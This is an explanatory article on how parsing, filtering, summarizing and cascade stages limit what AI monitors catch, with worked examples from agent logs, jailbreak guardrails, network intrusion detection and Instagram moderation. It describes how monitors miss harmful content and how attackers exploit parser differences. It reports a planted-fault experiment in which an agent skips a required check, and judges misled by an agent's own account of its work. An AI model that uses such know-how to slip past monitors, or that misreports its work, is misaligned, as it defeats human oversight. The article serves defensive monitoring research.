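# How parsing, filtering and summarizing limit what AI monitors can catch

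## What a monitoring pipeline is and why its first stage limits the rest

An AI monitor is a system that inspects content, or the actions of another AI system, and allows, blocks or flags them. Companies use monitors to screen social media posts and chatbot prompts, and increasingly to watch AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps by calling software tools. Most monitors consist of several programs. Typically one program turns a file or a log into text, another shortens the text or discards whatever looks harmless, and then a classifier or a language model makes the decision, so the component that decides rarely receives the original. Monitors are built this way because careful reading by a large model is slow and expensive, and an agent's full log can be too long for a model to read well.

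This makes it harder to tell why something harmful got through. The deciding model may have misjudged what it read, and a better model might help. But if an earlier program had already removed the evidence, a better model would have missed it too.

### One refund, from log to decision

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer support desk where an agent can pay refunds. The written procedure requires the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, and then confirm that the item is eligible before paying. Mohammadi then planted faults in correct runs. In one of these faults, the agent skips the eligibility check and pays anyway. For a full-price refund, the amount is still correct and the reply to the customer is identical to the one in the correct run.

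Suppose a company monitors this agent. The complete log, with every tool call and every result, is the *raw record*. Everything between the raw record and the final decision is the *front end*, which may be a parser, a text extractor, a filter, a routing rule, a summarizer, or a sequence of these. Here the front end keeps the customer's request and the agent's final reply and discards the steps between them. The *judge*, the component that makes the final decision, reads those two texts and either allows the case or flags it. Flagged cases go to a human reviewer, who can open the full log. Nobody opens the log of a case that the judge allowed, so the reviewer can't catch a problem that the judge missed because the front end discarded the evidence.

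A few rates describe how well such a pipeline works. *Recall* is the share of harmful items that it catches, and the *miss rate* is the share that it lets through, so the two add up to one. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags. *Coverage* is the share of items, or of an agent's actions, that reach the judge. A recall figure means little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor can get perfect recall by flagging everything.

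Mohammadi's results illustrate this. The judge, an open model with 14 billion parameters, read only the request and the reply. Its recall ranged from 34% to 76% across four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged. But it flagged the correct versions of those runs just as often, because the text it read was identical, so it could not tell faulty runs from correct ones.

### Three front-end failures

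The refund monitor fails because of *content dropped*, meaning that the front end left out evidence that was in the raw record. Length limits are a common cause. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examines a guardrail (a monitor on a language model's inputs and outputs) built for texts of up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). In one test, each input held a source passage, then a question, then the answer the guardrail was supposed to check. The limit cut off both the question and the answer in over 60% of inputs between 257 and 1,000 tokens long, and in every longer input.

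With *content distorted*, the judge receives text that no longer means what the raw record meant. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) traces such a case in 2,334 public records of agents doing airline customer-service tasks. To compute a score, the grading program replayed the correct actions through the same function that logged the agent's actions. As a result, 68% of the records show the grader's actions as the agent's own. In 58 records the agent had called no tool, but the log shows the complete correct sequence, so a judge that relied on it would approve of an agent that did nothing. Distortion can also occur when two programs interpret the same data differently, which is an *interpretation conflict*, or when one component of an AI system writes a text for the next to act on, a *handoff*, and the text changes the sense of what the component read.

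The remaining failure, *items never sent on*, occurs in cascades. A *cascade* is a chain of classifiers in which one that uses little compute decides which items reach one that uses more. Passing an item up the chain is called *escalation*. The first stage might count words, or it might be a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a cascade for catching jailbreaks, prompts written to make a chatbot break its rules. A word-frequency classifier handled most of the traffic and escalated a prompt to a neural model only when the prompt's score was within 0.15 of the midpoint on a scale from 0 to 1.

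On attacks from sources that were absent from its training data, the cheap classifier labelled 2,307 of 3,196 as harmless. Escalation recovered 397 of them. That leaves about 60% of the attacks undetected, although the same neural model caught 97.5% when it read every prompt itself. The cheap classifier was wrong and confident at once, so the rule for escalating uncertain cases did not fire. (Majhi and colleagues describe all 2,307 as too confident to escalate, which can't be quite right if the neural model recovered 397 of them. The pattern survives the correction.)

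### The raw-record comparison

A test called the *raw-record comparison* separates these failures from errors of judgement. It gives the judge the raw record of an item that the pipeline missed and checks whether the judge's decision changes. If the judge now flags the item, the front end was at fault; otherwise, the judge had the evidence and failed to use it. For items the filter never sent on, the equivalent is to run the judge on a random sample of what the filter dismissed.

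Mohammadi in effect ran one. The same 14-billion-parameter model, with every step of the run to read and an instruction to check each of them, flagged every fault of the four types that had been invisible in the reply. It flagged none of 100 correct runs. Two things had changed, the text and the instruction, so Mohammadi also tested the full text with the old question about the reply alone. The flag rate on faulty runs then exceeded the rate on their correct versions by 69 percentage points, against 100 with the new instruction and zero with the reply only. Most of the gain came from what the judge could read. (A hundred correct runs is a small sample. The true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%, and if 5% of real cases were faulty, nearly half of all flags might then be false.)

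In the same experiment, the judge also made an error of judgement that the front end did not cause. One planted fault added an invented promise to the agent's reply, which the judge could read with or without the rest of the log. The gap between faulty and correct runs was 18 points with the full log and 16 without it.

Both kinds of error can occur in the same pipeline. The kNNGuard audit removed the length limit, but a nearest-neighbour check of the same general type still performed near chance at deciding whether an answer fitted its source passage. Repairing the front end was necessary but would have achieved nothing by itself.

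What counts as a raw record matters in this comparison, because an agent's log often includes the agent's own account of what it did, and a judge may accept that account as true. *Don't Read the Log* (2026) tested judges that received an AI-generated video clip together with the generating agent's account. Three open-weight judges accepted 78–90% of the clips in which the requested event was visibly missing. The strongest closed models did not have this weakness. Still, an auditor who gives a judge the full log may be including the agent's own claims, and those claims alone can make the judge's decision worse.

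Items that could not be scored need their own category, and should count against coverage rather than as harmless. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, found that tools that test AI systems by attacking them routinely record "attack failed" when the scorer could not evaluate the attempt, for instance because the response was truncated. If a scorer has recall of 0.90 on the attacks it can evaluate, but cannot evaluate 20% of the successful attacks, its effective recall is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. Noumi and colleagues argue that the unscoreable share is probably larger among successful attacks than among failed ones, so the error makes a system look safer than it is.

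### Why a better judge cannot recover lost evidence

A short proof shows that a front end limits everything after it. Let *F* be the front end, which turns a raw record *x* into an output *F(x)* and may be randomized. Let *J* be any judge that reads *F(x)* and then flags or allows the record. A second judge, *J′*, receives the raw record, runs *F* on it, and then runs *J* on the result. *J′* flags each record with the same probability as *J*, so it has the same recall and false-alarm rate.

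This argument holds for any judge *J*. Some judge working before the front end can match every combination of recall and false alarms that a judge can reach after it. The front end can therefore only preserve or worsen the best achievable trade-off between the two rates. The same is true of a filter, which outputs a blank for each item it dismisses. Any judge has to treat all blanks alike, and in practice it allows them.

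Statisticians have long known that processing cannot make two probability distributions easier to tell apart. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019), a work on protecting individuals in published data, states this as a lemma. The result is welcome in privacy research, because a guarantee should survive whatever an analyst does to the data afterwards, but it is a problem for someone building a monitor. The paper also gives a converse, due to Blackwell. If one pair of distributions is at least as hard to tell apart as another at every false-alarm rate, then some randomized processing turns the easier pair into the harder one. *Le Cam meets LeCun* (2014) gives the corresponding theorem for expected loss. The lowest achievable expected loss does not fall when processed data replace the original, however one weighs misses against false alarms and however common harm is.

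A standard quantity puts a number on the limit. Write P₁ for the distribution of harmful records and P₀ for the distribution of harmless ones. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to the same set of records:

TV(P₁, P₀) = max over all sets A of |P₁(A) − P₀(A)|

If A is the set of records that a judge flags, then P₁(A) is the judge's recall and P₀(A) is its false-alarm rate. The total variation distance (TV) is therefore the largest gap between recall and false-alarm rate that any judge can achieve. It ranges from 0, where no judge does better than guessing, to 1, where perfect separation is possible. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) states the same bound for AI monitors: balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless items allowed, cannot exceed ½ + ½·TV. A judge reaches this ceiling by flagging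 every record that is more probable among harmful records than among harmless ones.

By the imitation argument, the distance measured on a front end's output is never larger than the distance measured on the raw records.

### A worked example, and the trouble with averages

Suppose harmful records differ from harmless ones only in how often they contain a single sign, such as a particular phrase, which appears in 80% of harmful records and 5% of harmless ones. The best a judge can do is flag every record with the sign. Recall is then 0.80 and the false-alarm rate is 0.05, a gap of 0.75.

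If a front end randomly loses the sign half of the time, the sign reaches the judge in 40% of harmful records and 2.5% of harmless ones, and the gap falls to 0.375. The monitor is weaker but still works to some extent. If the front end instead keeps the sign in harmless records and loses it only from harmful ones, until it appears in 5% of both groups, the gap is zero.

To compare these two front ends on an ordinary test of quality, assume 10,000 records, of which 100 are harmful. The sign then appears in 80 of the harmful records and 495 of the harmless ones, or 575 in all.

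| Front end | Sign visible in harmful records | Sign visible in harmless records | Largest gap | Signs preserved, of 575 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw record) | 80% | 5% | 0.75 | 575 |
| Loses half of all signs at random | 40% | 2.5% | 0.375 | about 288 |
| Loses signs only from harmful records | 5% | 5% | 0 | 500 |

The front end that makes the monitor useless preserves 87% of the signs and leaves more than 99% of the records unchanged, while the one that only weakens the monitor preserves half of the signs. Choosing between them by average fidelity would therefore strongly favor the worse one.

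Selective loss of this sort might seem contrived. With accidental errors it mostly would be. But people who write harmful content choose their inputs, and they have every reason to look for forms that a front end handles badly. A sample of ordinary documents contains few such forms, so a converter's average accuracy on that sample is a poor guide to its performance on crafted inputs. (The damage has an odd floor. If the sign disappeared from harmful records altogether, its presence would become weak evidence of harmlessness, and an ideal judge would regain a gap of 0.05.)

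### What the limit does not prove

The theorem is about ideal judges, which extract everything a record contains. A front end can help real judges, which miss some of it.

Encryption is the clearest case. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) point out that an encrypted message and its plain text are equally informative to a reader with unlimited computing power, but actual readers can't use the encrypted version until somebody decrypts it. They define usable information relative to the set of predictions a limited observer can make, so processing can create it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a newer measure of what such observers can learn from data. This is consistent with the proof above, because decryption discards nothing. The ceiling stays the same, and the real judge gets closer to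 it.

Front ends that discard material can also help. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guardrails on short unsafe passages placed inside harmless text from Wikipedia. As the total length grew from roughly 250 words to 32,000, recall on the unsafe passages fell by about 50 percentage points on average, while results on safe passages barely changed. Dilution by harmless text was the main cause, and length itself was a smaller one. When Chen and colleagues filled the same space with copies of the unsafe passage, recall fell by 18 points, compared with 51 with harmless filler.

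They then restricted which text was visible to six of the guardrails. Recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2% when only the unsafe passage was visible, and dropped to 24.0% when an equal amount of random filler was visible instead. So a front end can discard almost the whole record and still improve the monitor if it keeps the unsafe passage.

Weaker evidence points the same way. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that five language models lost between 13.9% and 85% of their performance on mathematics, question answering and coding as inputs grew, even when they could retrieve all the relevant information. In *StepShield* (2026), a judge of agents' actions had a recall of 0.62 when it read the five preceding steps and 0.60 when it read the whole history. That difference is small, but it gives no reason to show the judge the whole history. The effect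 of length also complicates the raw-record comparison, because a judge that still misses the harm in a very long record may have failed because of the length. An auditor should then test the judge on the relevant passage alone before concluding that its judgement is at fault.

A monitor that checks only part of the data depends on someone knowing in advance which part is relevant. Xu studied monitors that run the same request twice and compare the responses to detect leaks of one customer's data into another customer's answer. Monitors that compared just the field the customer had asked about caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the response. Monitors that compared everything caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but they also flagged 75.7% of clean traffic.

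Xu's experiments also measure how far real judges fall short of the ceiling when nothing has been removed. In one arrangement, the leaked value is of the wrong type, such as a blood group where a delivery address should be. The total variation distance is 1, and a 20-line script scores 100%, but nine language models averaged a balanced accuracy of 60.9%, where guessing gives 50%. Adding a sentence that told the model to check whether the value was the right kind of thing for the field raised the average from 58.9% to 83.8% across the seven models tested both ways. In another arrangement, Xu made clean and leaking answers statistically identical, and the same sentence changed nothing, as the bound implies.

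This is a reason not to blame the front end by default. If a judge operates 39 points below its ceiling, a front end that lowers the ceiling by 10 may not reduce what the monitor catches today. The limit shows that a front end can be what holds a monitor back, and that once it is, work on the judge is wasted. Determining whether this is true of a given monitor requires measuring it.

### Cascade arithmetic

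For cascades the ceiling takes an especially simple form. A harmful item is caught only if the filter escalates it and the judge then flags it, so

total recall = filter's recall × judge's recall on the items it receives

If the filter has a recall of 0.90 and the judge has a recall of 0.95 on the items it receives, the pipeline's total recall is 0.855. Out of 1,000 harmful items, the filter misses 100 and the judge misses 45 of the remaining 900. A perfect judge would catch those 45 and raise the total to 0.90, the maximum possible with this filter. Raising the filter's recall to 0.95 instead would bring the total slightly higher, to 0.9025 (0.95 × 0.95), as long as the judge does equally well on the extra items.

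The judge's recall has to be measured on the items it receives, because it may differ from the judge's recall over all harmful items. If the filter has a recall of 0.90 and the judge has a recall of 0.95 over all harmful items, total recall is 0.90 when the judge misses only items that the filter has already lost, and 0.85 when it misses only items that the filter escalated. One cannot get the exact total by testing the two stages separately on all harmful items and multiplying their recalls.

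Operators accept the loss of recall partly because of cost and partly because false-alarm rates multiply as well. In an example from Noumi and colleagues, 5% of attempted attacks on an AI system succeed. A crude scorer with recall 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30 flags 330 of 1,000 attempts, 45 of which succeeded. A second scorer with recall 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 then scores only the flagged attempts. If the two err independently, about 67 flags remain, and 38 are correct. The share of flags that are correct rises from 14% to 57%, while recall falls from 0.90 to 0.765. For a team with few human reviewers, that may be a sensible trade-off, and operators make similar ones when they screen chatbot conversations or automatically check a coding agent's commands.

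Stages can also run in parallel, where both read every item and either can flag it. A harmful item then gets through only if both miss it. With the same miss rates of 0.10 and 0.05, and independent errors, the combined miss rate is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 and recall is 0.995. But the expensive judge then has to read everything, which the cascade was meant to avoid. Parallel stages also produce more false alarms. If each stage flags 5% of harmless items, together they flag 9.75%, whereas in series they would flag 0.25%.

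Running two scorers in parallel improves recall only if they miss different items. If the cheaper classifier misses every item that the judge misses, the pair still misses 5% of harmful items, the same as the judge alone. In series, shared errors leave false alarms in place, because a second scorer that wrongly flags the same items as the first will confirm every false alarm it receives.

Language models do share errors, to a striking degree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families to classify the logical relation between 1,000 pairs of sentences. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, where independent errors would predict fewer than one. Kohli summarizes the dependence with a standard formula from survey statistics, in which *k* is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors:

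effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding judges with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and its best single member was right on 71.8%. Classifying sentence pairs is a different task from safety monitoring, and people also disagree about some of these items. However, Kohli could attribute only a small part of the shortfall to shared difficulty.

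Findings conflict on whether it helps to use a second judge from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models from the same developer, and also between models that are individually more accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found judges from different providers about as correlated as judges from the same one. Changing vendors is probably a weak safeguard, but using a different type of detector looks more promising. On attacks of a familiar kind, Majhi and colleagues found only a 23% overlap between the errors of a word-frequency classifier and those of their neural model.

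Even very different judges share errors if they share a front end. If a text extractor omits the detail that reveals a problem, no judge that reads only the extracted text will see it, whatever its architecture or vendor. For those documents, a second judge is useful only if it has separate access to the raw record. For example, one model can look at the page image while another reads the extracted text.

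## When a security checker and the system it protects read the same data differently

The raw record in the refund example had one meaning, which the front end either kept or lost, but the meaning of many kinds of data depends on which program reads them. A security checker can have a complete, unaltered copy of the data and still make the wrong decision, because the system it protects reads the same bytes differently. Security engineers ran into this problem long before language models existed, when they tried to monitor computer networks.

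### Network detectors in the 1990s

A network intrusion detection system watches an organization's traffic for signs of an attack. Data cross a network in small units called packets. In the 1990s, the usual detector received a copy of every packet, reassembled the packets into messages (the front end), and searched the messages for strings known from earlier attacks (the judge). It worked passively on these copies, so it didn't slow the traffic.

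Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, argued that this design was fundamentally flawed. What matters about a packet is what the receiving machine does with it, and the detector had to predict that from a different machine, often at a different point in the network. Operating systems varied in how they treated unusual packets. From the traffic alone, the detector could not determine which treatment would apply, or even whether a packet would arrive. An attacker could exploit this so that the detector reconstructed one message and the target another. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular commercial detectors, and every one was vulnerable to every class of attack they tried. (They built these attacks for the purpose, so the result doesn't tell us how often real intruders got through this way.)

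Some of these failures were due to poor engineering. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, point out that none of the four products correctly reassembled packets that arrived in fragments, which a more careful product could do. But careful engineering can't close two other gaps. Internet standards don't fully specify how to handle rare cases, so two machines may build different messages from the same packets. And a detector without a map of the network can't determine which packets reach their destination. In both cases the detector needs facts about the receiver that are not in the traffic.

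A harmful session and a harmless one can consist of identical packets sent to machines that read them differently. The total variation distance between such sessions is zero until someone adds information about the receiver, so the judge can't tell them apart even with every packet. An auditor who ran the raw-record comparison as usual would wrongly blame the judge. The comparison has to use the data as the receiving system read them.

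Traffic built to exploit these differences looks strange, but Handley and colleagues give two reasons why flagging strange traffic helps less than one would hope. The operator would learn only that some attack may be in progress, not which one. Real networks also carry a fair amount of very odd but harmless traffic, so the detector would raise many false alarms.

### Why two parsers disagree

The standard definition of an interpretation conflict is MITRE's *CWE-436*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. In such a conflict, one product handles inputs or steps differently from another, then acts wrongly because it relies on incorrect information about the other's state. The entry lists Ptacek and Newsham's finding as its first example and says the weakness generally occurs in proxies, firewalls, antivirus software and other intermediaries. MITRE files it under "Improper Interaction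 Between Multiple Correctly-Behaving Entities". The weakness is hard to find because each program may pass all of its own tests. A *parser differential* is an interpretation conflict in which two parsers, programs that turn a string of bytes into structured data, get different results from the same input.

Kallus and Smith (2023), in *dippy_gram*, gave six popular Python libraries a malformed web address for example.com, with a full stop where "http" should be. All six accepted it without an error. Three read the host (the machine to contact) as example.com, one read the host as the full stop, one treated the whole string as a path with no host, and one returned an object with every field empty. If a link checker uses one of these libraries to compare hosts with a blocklist, and the program that fetches the page uses another, the checker may approve one host while the program contacts a different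 one.

Ali and Smith, in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, traced 18 known cases to their root causes. They chose cases with well-documented causes, so the survey shows what can go wrong but not how often. One cause is vague or competing specifications. Web addresses have two rival standards, and one of them leaves error handling to each programmer. The specification for JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange structured data, recommends but does not require that names within an object be unique. When a name appears twice, parsers differ in which value they keep.

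Parsers can also disagree because they accept malformed input. When an input breaks the rules, the specification may no longer determine what it means, and each parser that accepts it anyway repairs it in its own way. Ali and Smith found that in many real parser differentials the input was invalid and both parsers should have rejected it, whereas the usual model assumes that the parsers disagree about a valid input.

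The problem also arises when a system uses separate libraries to check data and to use it. Android once verified app packages with a parser written in Java and unpacked them with another written in C++. Differences between the two parsers let attackers install code that Android had not verified.

Two programs can parse the same data identically and still act on it differently. In a vulnerability at GitLab, a platform for hosting code, a proxy and the server behind it parsed a request the same way, but the server obeyed an optional header that the proxy ignored. Comparing the parsed output would have found no difference. People can also read data differently from the system, since source code can look innocuous on screen and compile into something else. This affects any monitor that sends doubtful cases to a human reviewer.

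### What no general procedure can decide

*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) argues that no general method can prove that two parsers for a complex format agree on every input. Its approach, *language-theoretic security*, treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language, a set of strings defined by a grammar, and ranks formats by how powerful a machine must be to recognize them.

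The simplest formats are regular, which means that a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory can recognize them. A program can compare two such machines by running them on the same input and tracking the pair of states they are in. If one machine has 20 states and the other has 30, there are at most 600 pairs, so the program can check whether any reachable pair has one machine accepting the input and the other rejecting it. *Certified Splitting* (2026) extends this method to tokenizers, which are programs that cut text into units. For units defined by regular patterns, the method either proves that two tokenizers cut every input the same way or produces an input that they cut differently.

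Formats with nesting, such as brackets within brackets, need a *context-free* grammar and a parser with a stack for memory. A program can still check whether two such grammars describe the same set of strings if both are deterministic, meaning roughly that the parser never has to guess. For context-free grammars in general, the problem is undecidable, so no program can answer correctly for every pair.

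The textbook proof uses Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). For any program *P*, one can write a context-free grammar that generates every string except a complete record of *P* running until it stops. If *P* never stops, no such record exists, so the grammar generates every string. A procedure that could always tell whether two grammars generate the same strings could therefore compare this grammar with one that generates every string and determine whether *P* stops, which is impossible.

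Sassaman and colleagues argue that a detector added to a vulnerable system has to read input exactly as that system does. For complex formats, nobody has a general way to verify this, and a more elaborate detector is harder to verify. They advise keeping formats as simple as the task allows and validating every input fully against its grammar. They also object to the common reading of Postel's law, the early internet maxim "be liberal in what you accept from others", because it improves compatibility but makes parsing less consistent.

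The theorem rules out a procedure that can tell, for every pair of context-free grammars, whether they accept the same strings. Someone may still be able to prove that two particular parsers agree. Ali and Smith point out that a security engineer also cares whether two grammars give each string the same structure, and that this stricter question is decidable for all context-free grammars. Adding a pair of brackets to each rule, to mark where its output begins and ends, makes the grammars deterministic, and a known procedure can then compare them.

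This doesn't help with many real formats. Most network protocols contain fields that give the length of other fields, which context-free grammars can't describe, and PDF files can contain whole programs. Many parsers don't follow a grammar at all. Ali and Smith found one that relied on a keyword search.

Engineers therefore rely mostly on differential testing, which feeds the same inputs to several parsers and compares the results. In *Interview with Sergey Bratus* (2020), Bratus, who helped found the language-theoretic school, told Farrow that the field did not yet have effective ways to search automatically for inputs that parsers read differently. The tools have since improved. Kallus and Smith found bugs in Python's standard library, and *PickleFuzzer* (2026) applies the method to pickle, a Python file format that security scanners check for malicious content.

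*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) shows that this can work well for a small, well-defined format. AI agents wrote programs that check the proofs produced by automated solvers. Two checkers for the same proof format agreed on all 14,555 test cases, including about 3,200 that they had to reject. The testing also uncovered six differences between parsers, which led to a single binding grammar for the input files. Still, passing tests cannot prove that two parsers always agree, and tools that compare only parsed output would miss a case like GitLab's.

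### Remedies and their costs

Handley and colleagues proposed *normalization*, in which a device in the path of the traffic rewrites it so that it can be read only one way. The detector and the receiver both get the rewritten version. If two copies of the same data conflict, for instance, the device keeps only one. The researchers identified more than 70 such rewrites. Their prototype processed 100,000 packets a second in memory, which suggested that a version built into an operating system could keep up with a 100-megabit link.

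A normalizer is a front end that may discard information, but the protected system never receives that information either. Discarding information becomes a problem when the checker reads a reduced version while the protected system acts on the original, because the checker can miss an attack in the part that was removed. If a company converts documents to plain text for its monitor, it is safer to give the agent that acts on them only that same plain text.

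The main drawback of normalization is that it changes legitimate traffic. One rewrite breaks traceroute, a standard tool for diagnosing network faults, because it overwrites a field that traceroute depends on. The normalizer also slows some connections and needs memory to keep track of them, and an attacker can try to exhaust that memory. When a passive detector is overloaded, it "fails open", meaning that traffic continues unexamined. A normalizer can instead "fail closed" by blocking what it can't process. This is safer, but an attacker may then be able to cut off legitimate users by overloading the normalizer.

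An organization doesn't have to alter the traffic if its detector has a profile of every receiving machine. Handley and colleagues questioned whether anyone could build such a database for a large site, and pointed out that the detector would also need a model of every operating system and application used there. Researchers later automated part of this by probing machines in advance and recording how each one resolves ambiguities, though a software update can make a profile wrong. Running the detector on the receiving machine removes the need to predict how that machine will read the traffic, but the organization then has to install and manage a detector on every machine instead of a few monitors on key links.

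The detector could also follow every possible reading at once. That works for a single lasting ambiguity with two readings, but *n* independent ambiguities of this kind produce 2ⁿ versions, and the attacker chooses *n*. Four ambiguities produce 16 versions, and thirty produce over a billion. A post on the IDS mailing list calls this approach fundamentally limited and suggests having the receiving machine work with the detector in real time instead.

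If one organization controls both the checker and the protected program, it can use a single parser for both. The checker parses the input once and passes on the result, so the program never has to parse the input again and possibly read it differently. Sassaman and colleagues cite the security researcher Tal Garfinkel, who warned people building monitors for operating systems that duplicating the system's own code "should be avoided at all costs". The checker should pass on the parsed result, not the original text. In a 2022 vulnerability in the video-calling app Zoom, the server parsed chat messages but preserved malformed characters when it wrote them out again, and the recipient's parser read the result differently. A bug in a shared parser affects both sides, but at least the checker then checks what the program will act on. The larger obstacle is that the two programs often come from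 different vendors or use different programming languages.

Developers can also prove a parser correct. *VUPER* (2026) presents a verified parser for a compact data format and lists many other verified parsers. Several are "non-malleable", meaning roughly that each value has only one valid encoding. But such proofs cover only what their specifications cover. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, six deliberately faulty versions of the code that prints the checker's verdict all passed verification at first.

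The bluntest remedy is to reject any input that breaks the grammar or can be read in more than one way. Every program in the system has to apply the same rule. Otherwise, as Ali and Smith note, differences in what they reject create a new parser differential.

A strict parser can also discard good data. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026) tested a small language model that labels threats in security logs. A strict parser extracted none of the model's threat labels because the model wrote the field name in a form the parser didn't expect. With a more tolerant parser, the same 50 outputs scored 76%. Accuracy on a second field, whose name matched, was 58% with both parsers. The strict parser discarded the labels silently, so its failure looked like the model's. A monitor that rejects an input should therefore record the rejection and either block the item or count it as unscored.

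### Inputs without a grammar

Much of the input to AI monitors is ordinary language or images, for which nobody can write a complete grammar. *CBCL* (2026), which presents a restricted language for messages between AI agents, reports an argument by von Hippel and Miyazono that AI security is fundamentally a language-theoretic problem. They see structured output parsing and tool use as key points of attack. The argument is convincing for those parts of a system. When an agent calls a tool to delete a file, the call has a fixed format, so an engineer can make sure that the monitor and the tool read the same file name, but no grammar can determine whether the user wanted that file deleted.

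The undecidability theorem doesn't apply to the meaning of a sentence or a picture, because there are no grammars to compare and often no agreed correct reading. But a language model that screens text for another model still has to predict how that model will interpret it, much as the detectors of 1998 had to predict how another machine would treat a packet. The two models may differ in which languages they handle well, how much text they can take in, or the resolution at which they process images.

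Some of these remedies carry over to AI monitors better than others. A monitor and an agent can share a front end, so that both receive the same pixels or extracted text, but each still interprets that input separately. A probe comes closer to a shared parser because it works from the agent's internal activations, which reflect how the agent interpreted the input, though it can still misclassify them. A profile of how a model interprets its input would have to be updated for each new version.

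Normalizing a text would mean paraphrasing it, and nobody can guarantee that a paraphrase keeps the meaning. If the agent receives only the paraphrase, the monitor at least checks the same words the agent acts on, though the agent may do its job worse. Rejecting everything ambiguous would rule out most ordinary language, but an operator can still reject ambiguity in the parts of an input that have a format, such as file types, character encodings and the arguments of tool calls.

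## Words inside pictures and coded language on social platforms

A social media post may combine a photograph, words printed on it and a typed caption. People take these in together, but moderation software has often handled them with separate models. Whether a post breaks the rules depends on the combination, because the accompanying text can make an otherwise forbidden picture acceptable or turn an innocent one into an insult.

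In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted a pink picture on Instagram as part of a breast cancer awareness campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, with descriptions such as "ripples" and "wounds", and a Portuguese title that made the purpose clear. Five of the photographs showed uncovered nipples. Facebook (now Meta), which owns Instagram, generally prohibited these but explicitly allowed them for breast cancer awareness. A classifier trained to find nudity in photos removed the post anyway.

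The user appealed to the company and then to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its wider recommendations don't. In *Case Decision 2020-004-IG-UA*, published in January 2021, the Board found that automated systems had failed to recognize the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared in Portuguese at the top left of the picture. Facebook learned of the mistake only when the Board raised it. It restored the post in December, after the Board took the case, but by then the October campaign was over.

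This was a false alarm, which a front end can cause as easily as a miss. The title showed that the post was not ordinary nudity. Adjusting the nudity classifier's threshold would not have solved the problem, because any setting that allowed this post would also have allowed equally revealing pictures with no medical purpose.

### How software reads the words in a picture

Optical character recognition turns the words in an image into text. *Rosetta* (Borisyuk, Gordo and Sivakumar, 2018) describes the system Facebook built to do this for hundreds of millions of images a day. The Board did not identify the software involved in the Brazilian case, but Rosetta's design shows where such a system can miss a title.

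Rosetta first resizes the image, which can make small print illegible. A detection model then draws a box around each area that probably contains a word, scores the boxes and keeps the most promising ones. If it misses a word, later steps can't recover it. A second model receives a crop of each box, scaled to a height of 32 pixels, and picks the most likely character at each position. It works without a dictionary, so it can read web addresses and unusual names, but nothing corrects a misread letter. It also reads each word separately, so it can't use neighbouring words to resolve a doubtful one. Borisyuk and colleagues list unfamiliar fonts, the variety of languages, special symbols and busy backgrounds among the difficulties.

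Finally, Rosetta stores the words and their positions in a database, where other programs can look them up. The stored text doesn't include what the photograph showed, so another program has to combine the text with the image. A nudity classifier that takes only pixels as input can't use even a perfect transcript. A program that searches the transcript for the English phrase "breast cancer" will still miss a picture containing the words "câncer de mama".

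The success rates of detecting and reading words multiply. Suppose the detector finds 95% of words, the second model reads 95% of those correctly, and an exemption requires both "câncer" and "mama". If errors are independent, the exemption works for 0.95⁴, or 81%, of the posts that deserve it. If errors always affect both words together, as they might when the words share a font and a background, the figure is 90%. Between one in ten and one in five of these posts would therefore be unprotected, even though each step succeeds 95% of the time.

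The Board's finding is compatible with a failure at any of these steps, including the last, where software reads the title correctly but the classifier never receives it. It may also be that no information was lost. If the classifier received the picture at full resolution, the pixels contained the title, but in a form that a model trained only to find nudity couldn't use. Text extraction would then have helped in the same way as decryption, by making information that was already there usable.

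### What Meta changed

The Board recommended that Facebook improve its detection of text on images so that its systems would stop wrongly flagging posts about breast cancer symptoms. It also asked for human review on appeal and for a continuous audit of a representative sample of automated removals.

Meta (2021) reported that it had made keyword-based improvements early that year and then launched a model that predicts whether an image containing nudity also relates to health. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025), better recognition of breast cancer context from text went live on Instagram in July 2021. Between 25 February and 27 March 2023, this change helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that the old system would have removed.

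Sending these posts to human reviewers is safer than approving them automatically, since anyone can write "breast cancer" on a pornographic image. But we can't tell from the figure of 2,500 posts how many the reviewers allowed, or how many legitimate posts the system still removed without review. Meta also gave a figure of 1,000 posts for 21 March to 18 April 2023. That is about 34 a day, compared with about 80 a day in the earlier period, even though the two periods overlap by a week. Meta may have counted differently, or there may have been fewer such posts. In either case, the 2,500 figure is a poor basis for estimating a yearly total.

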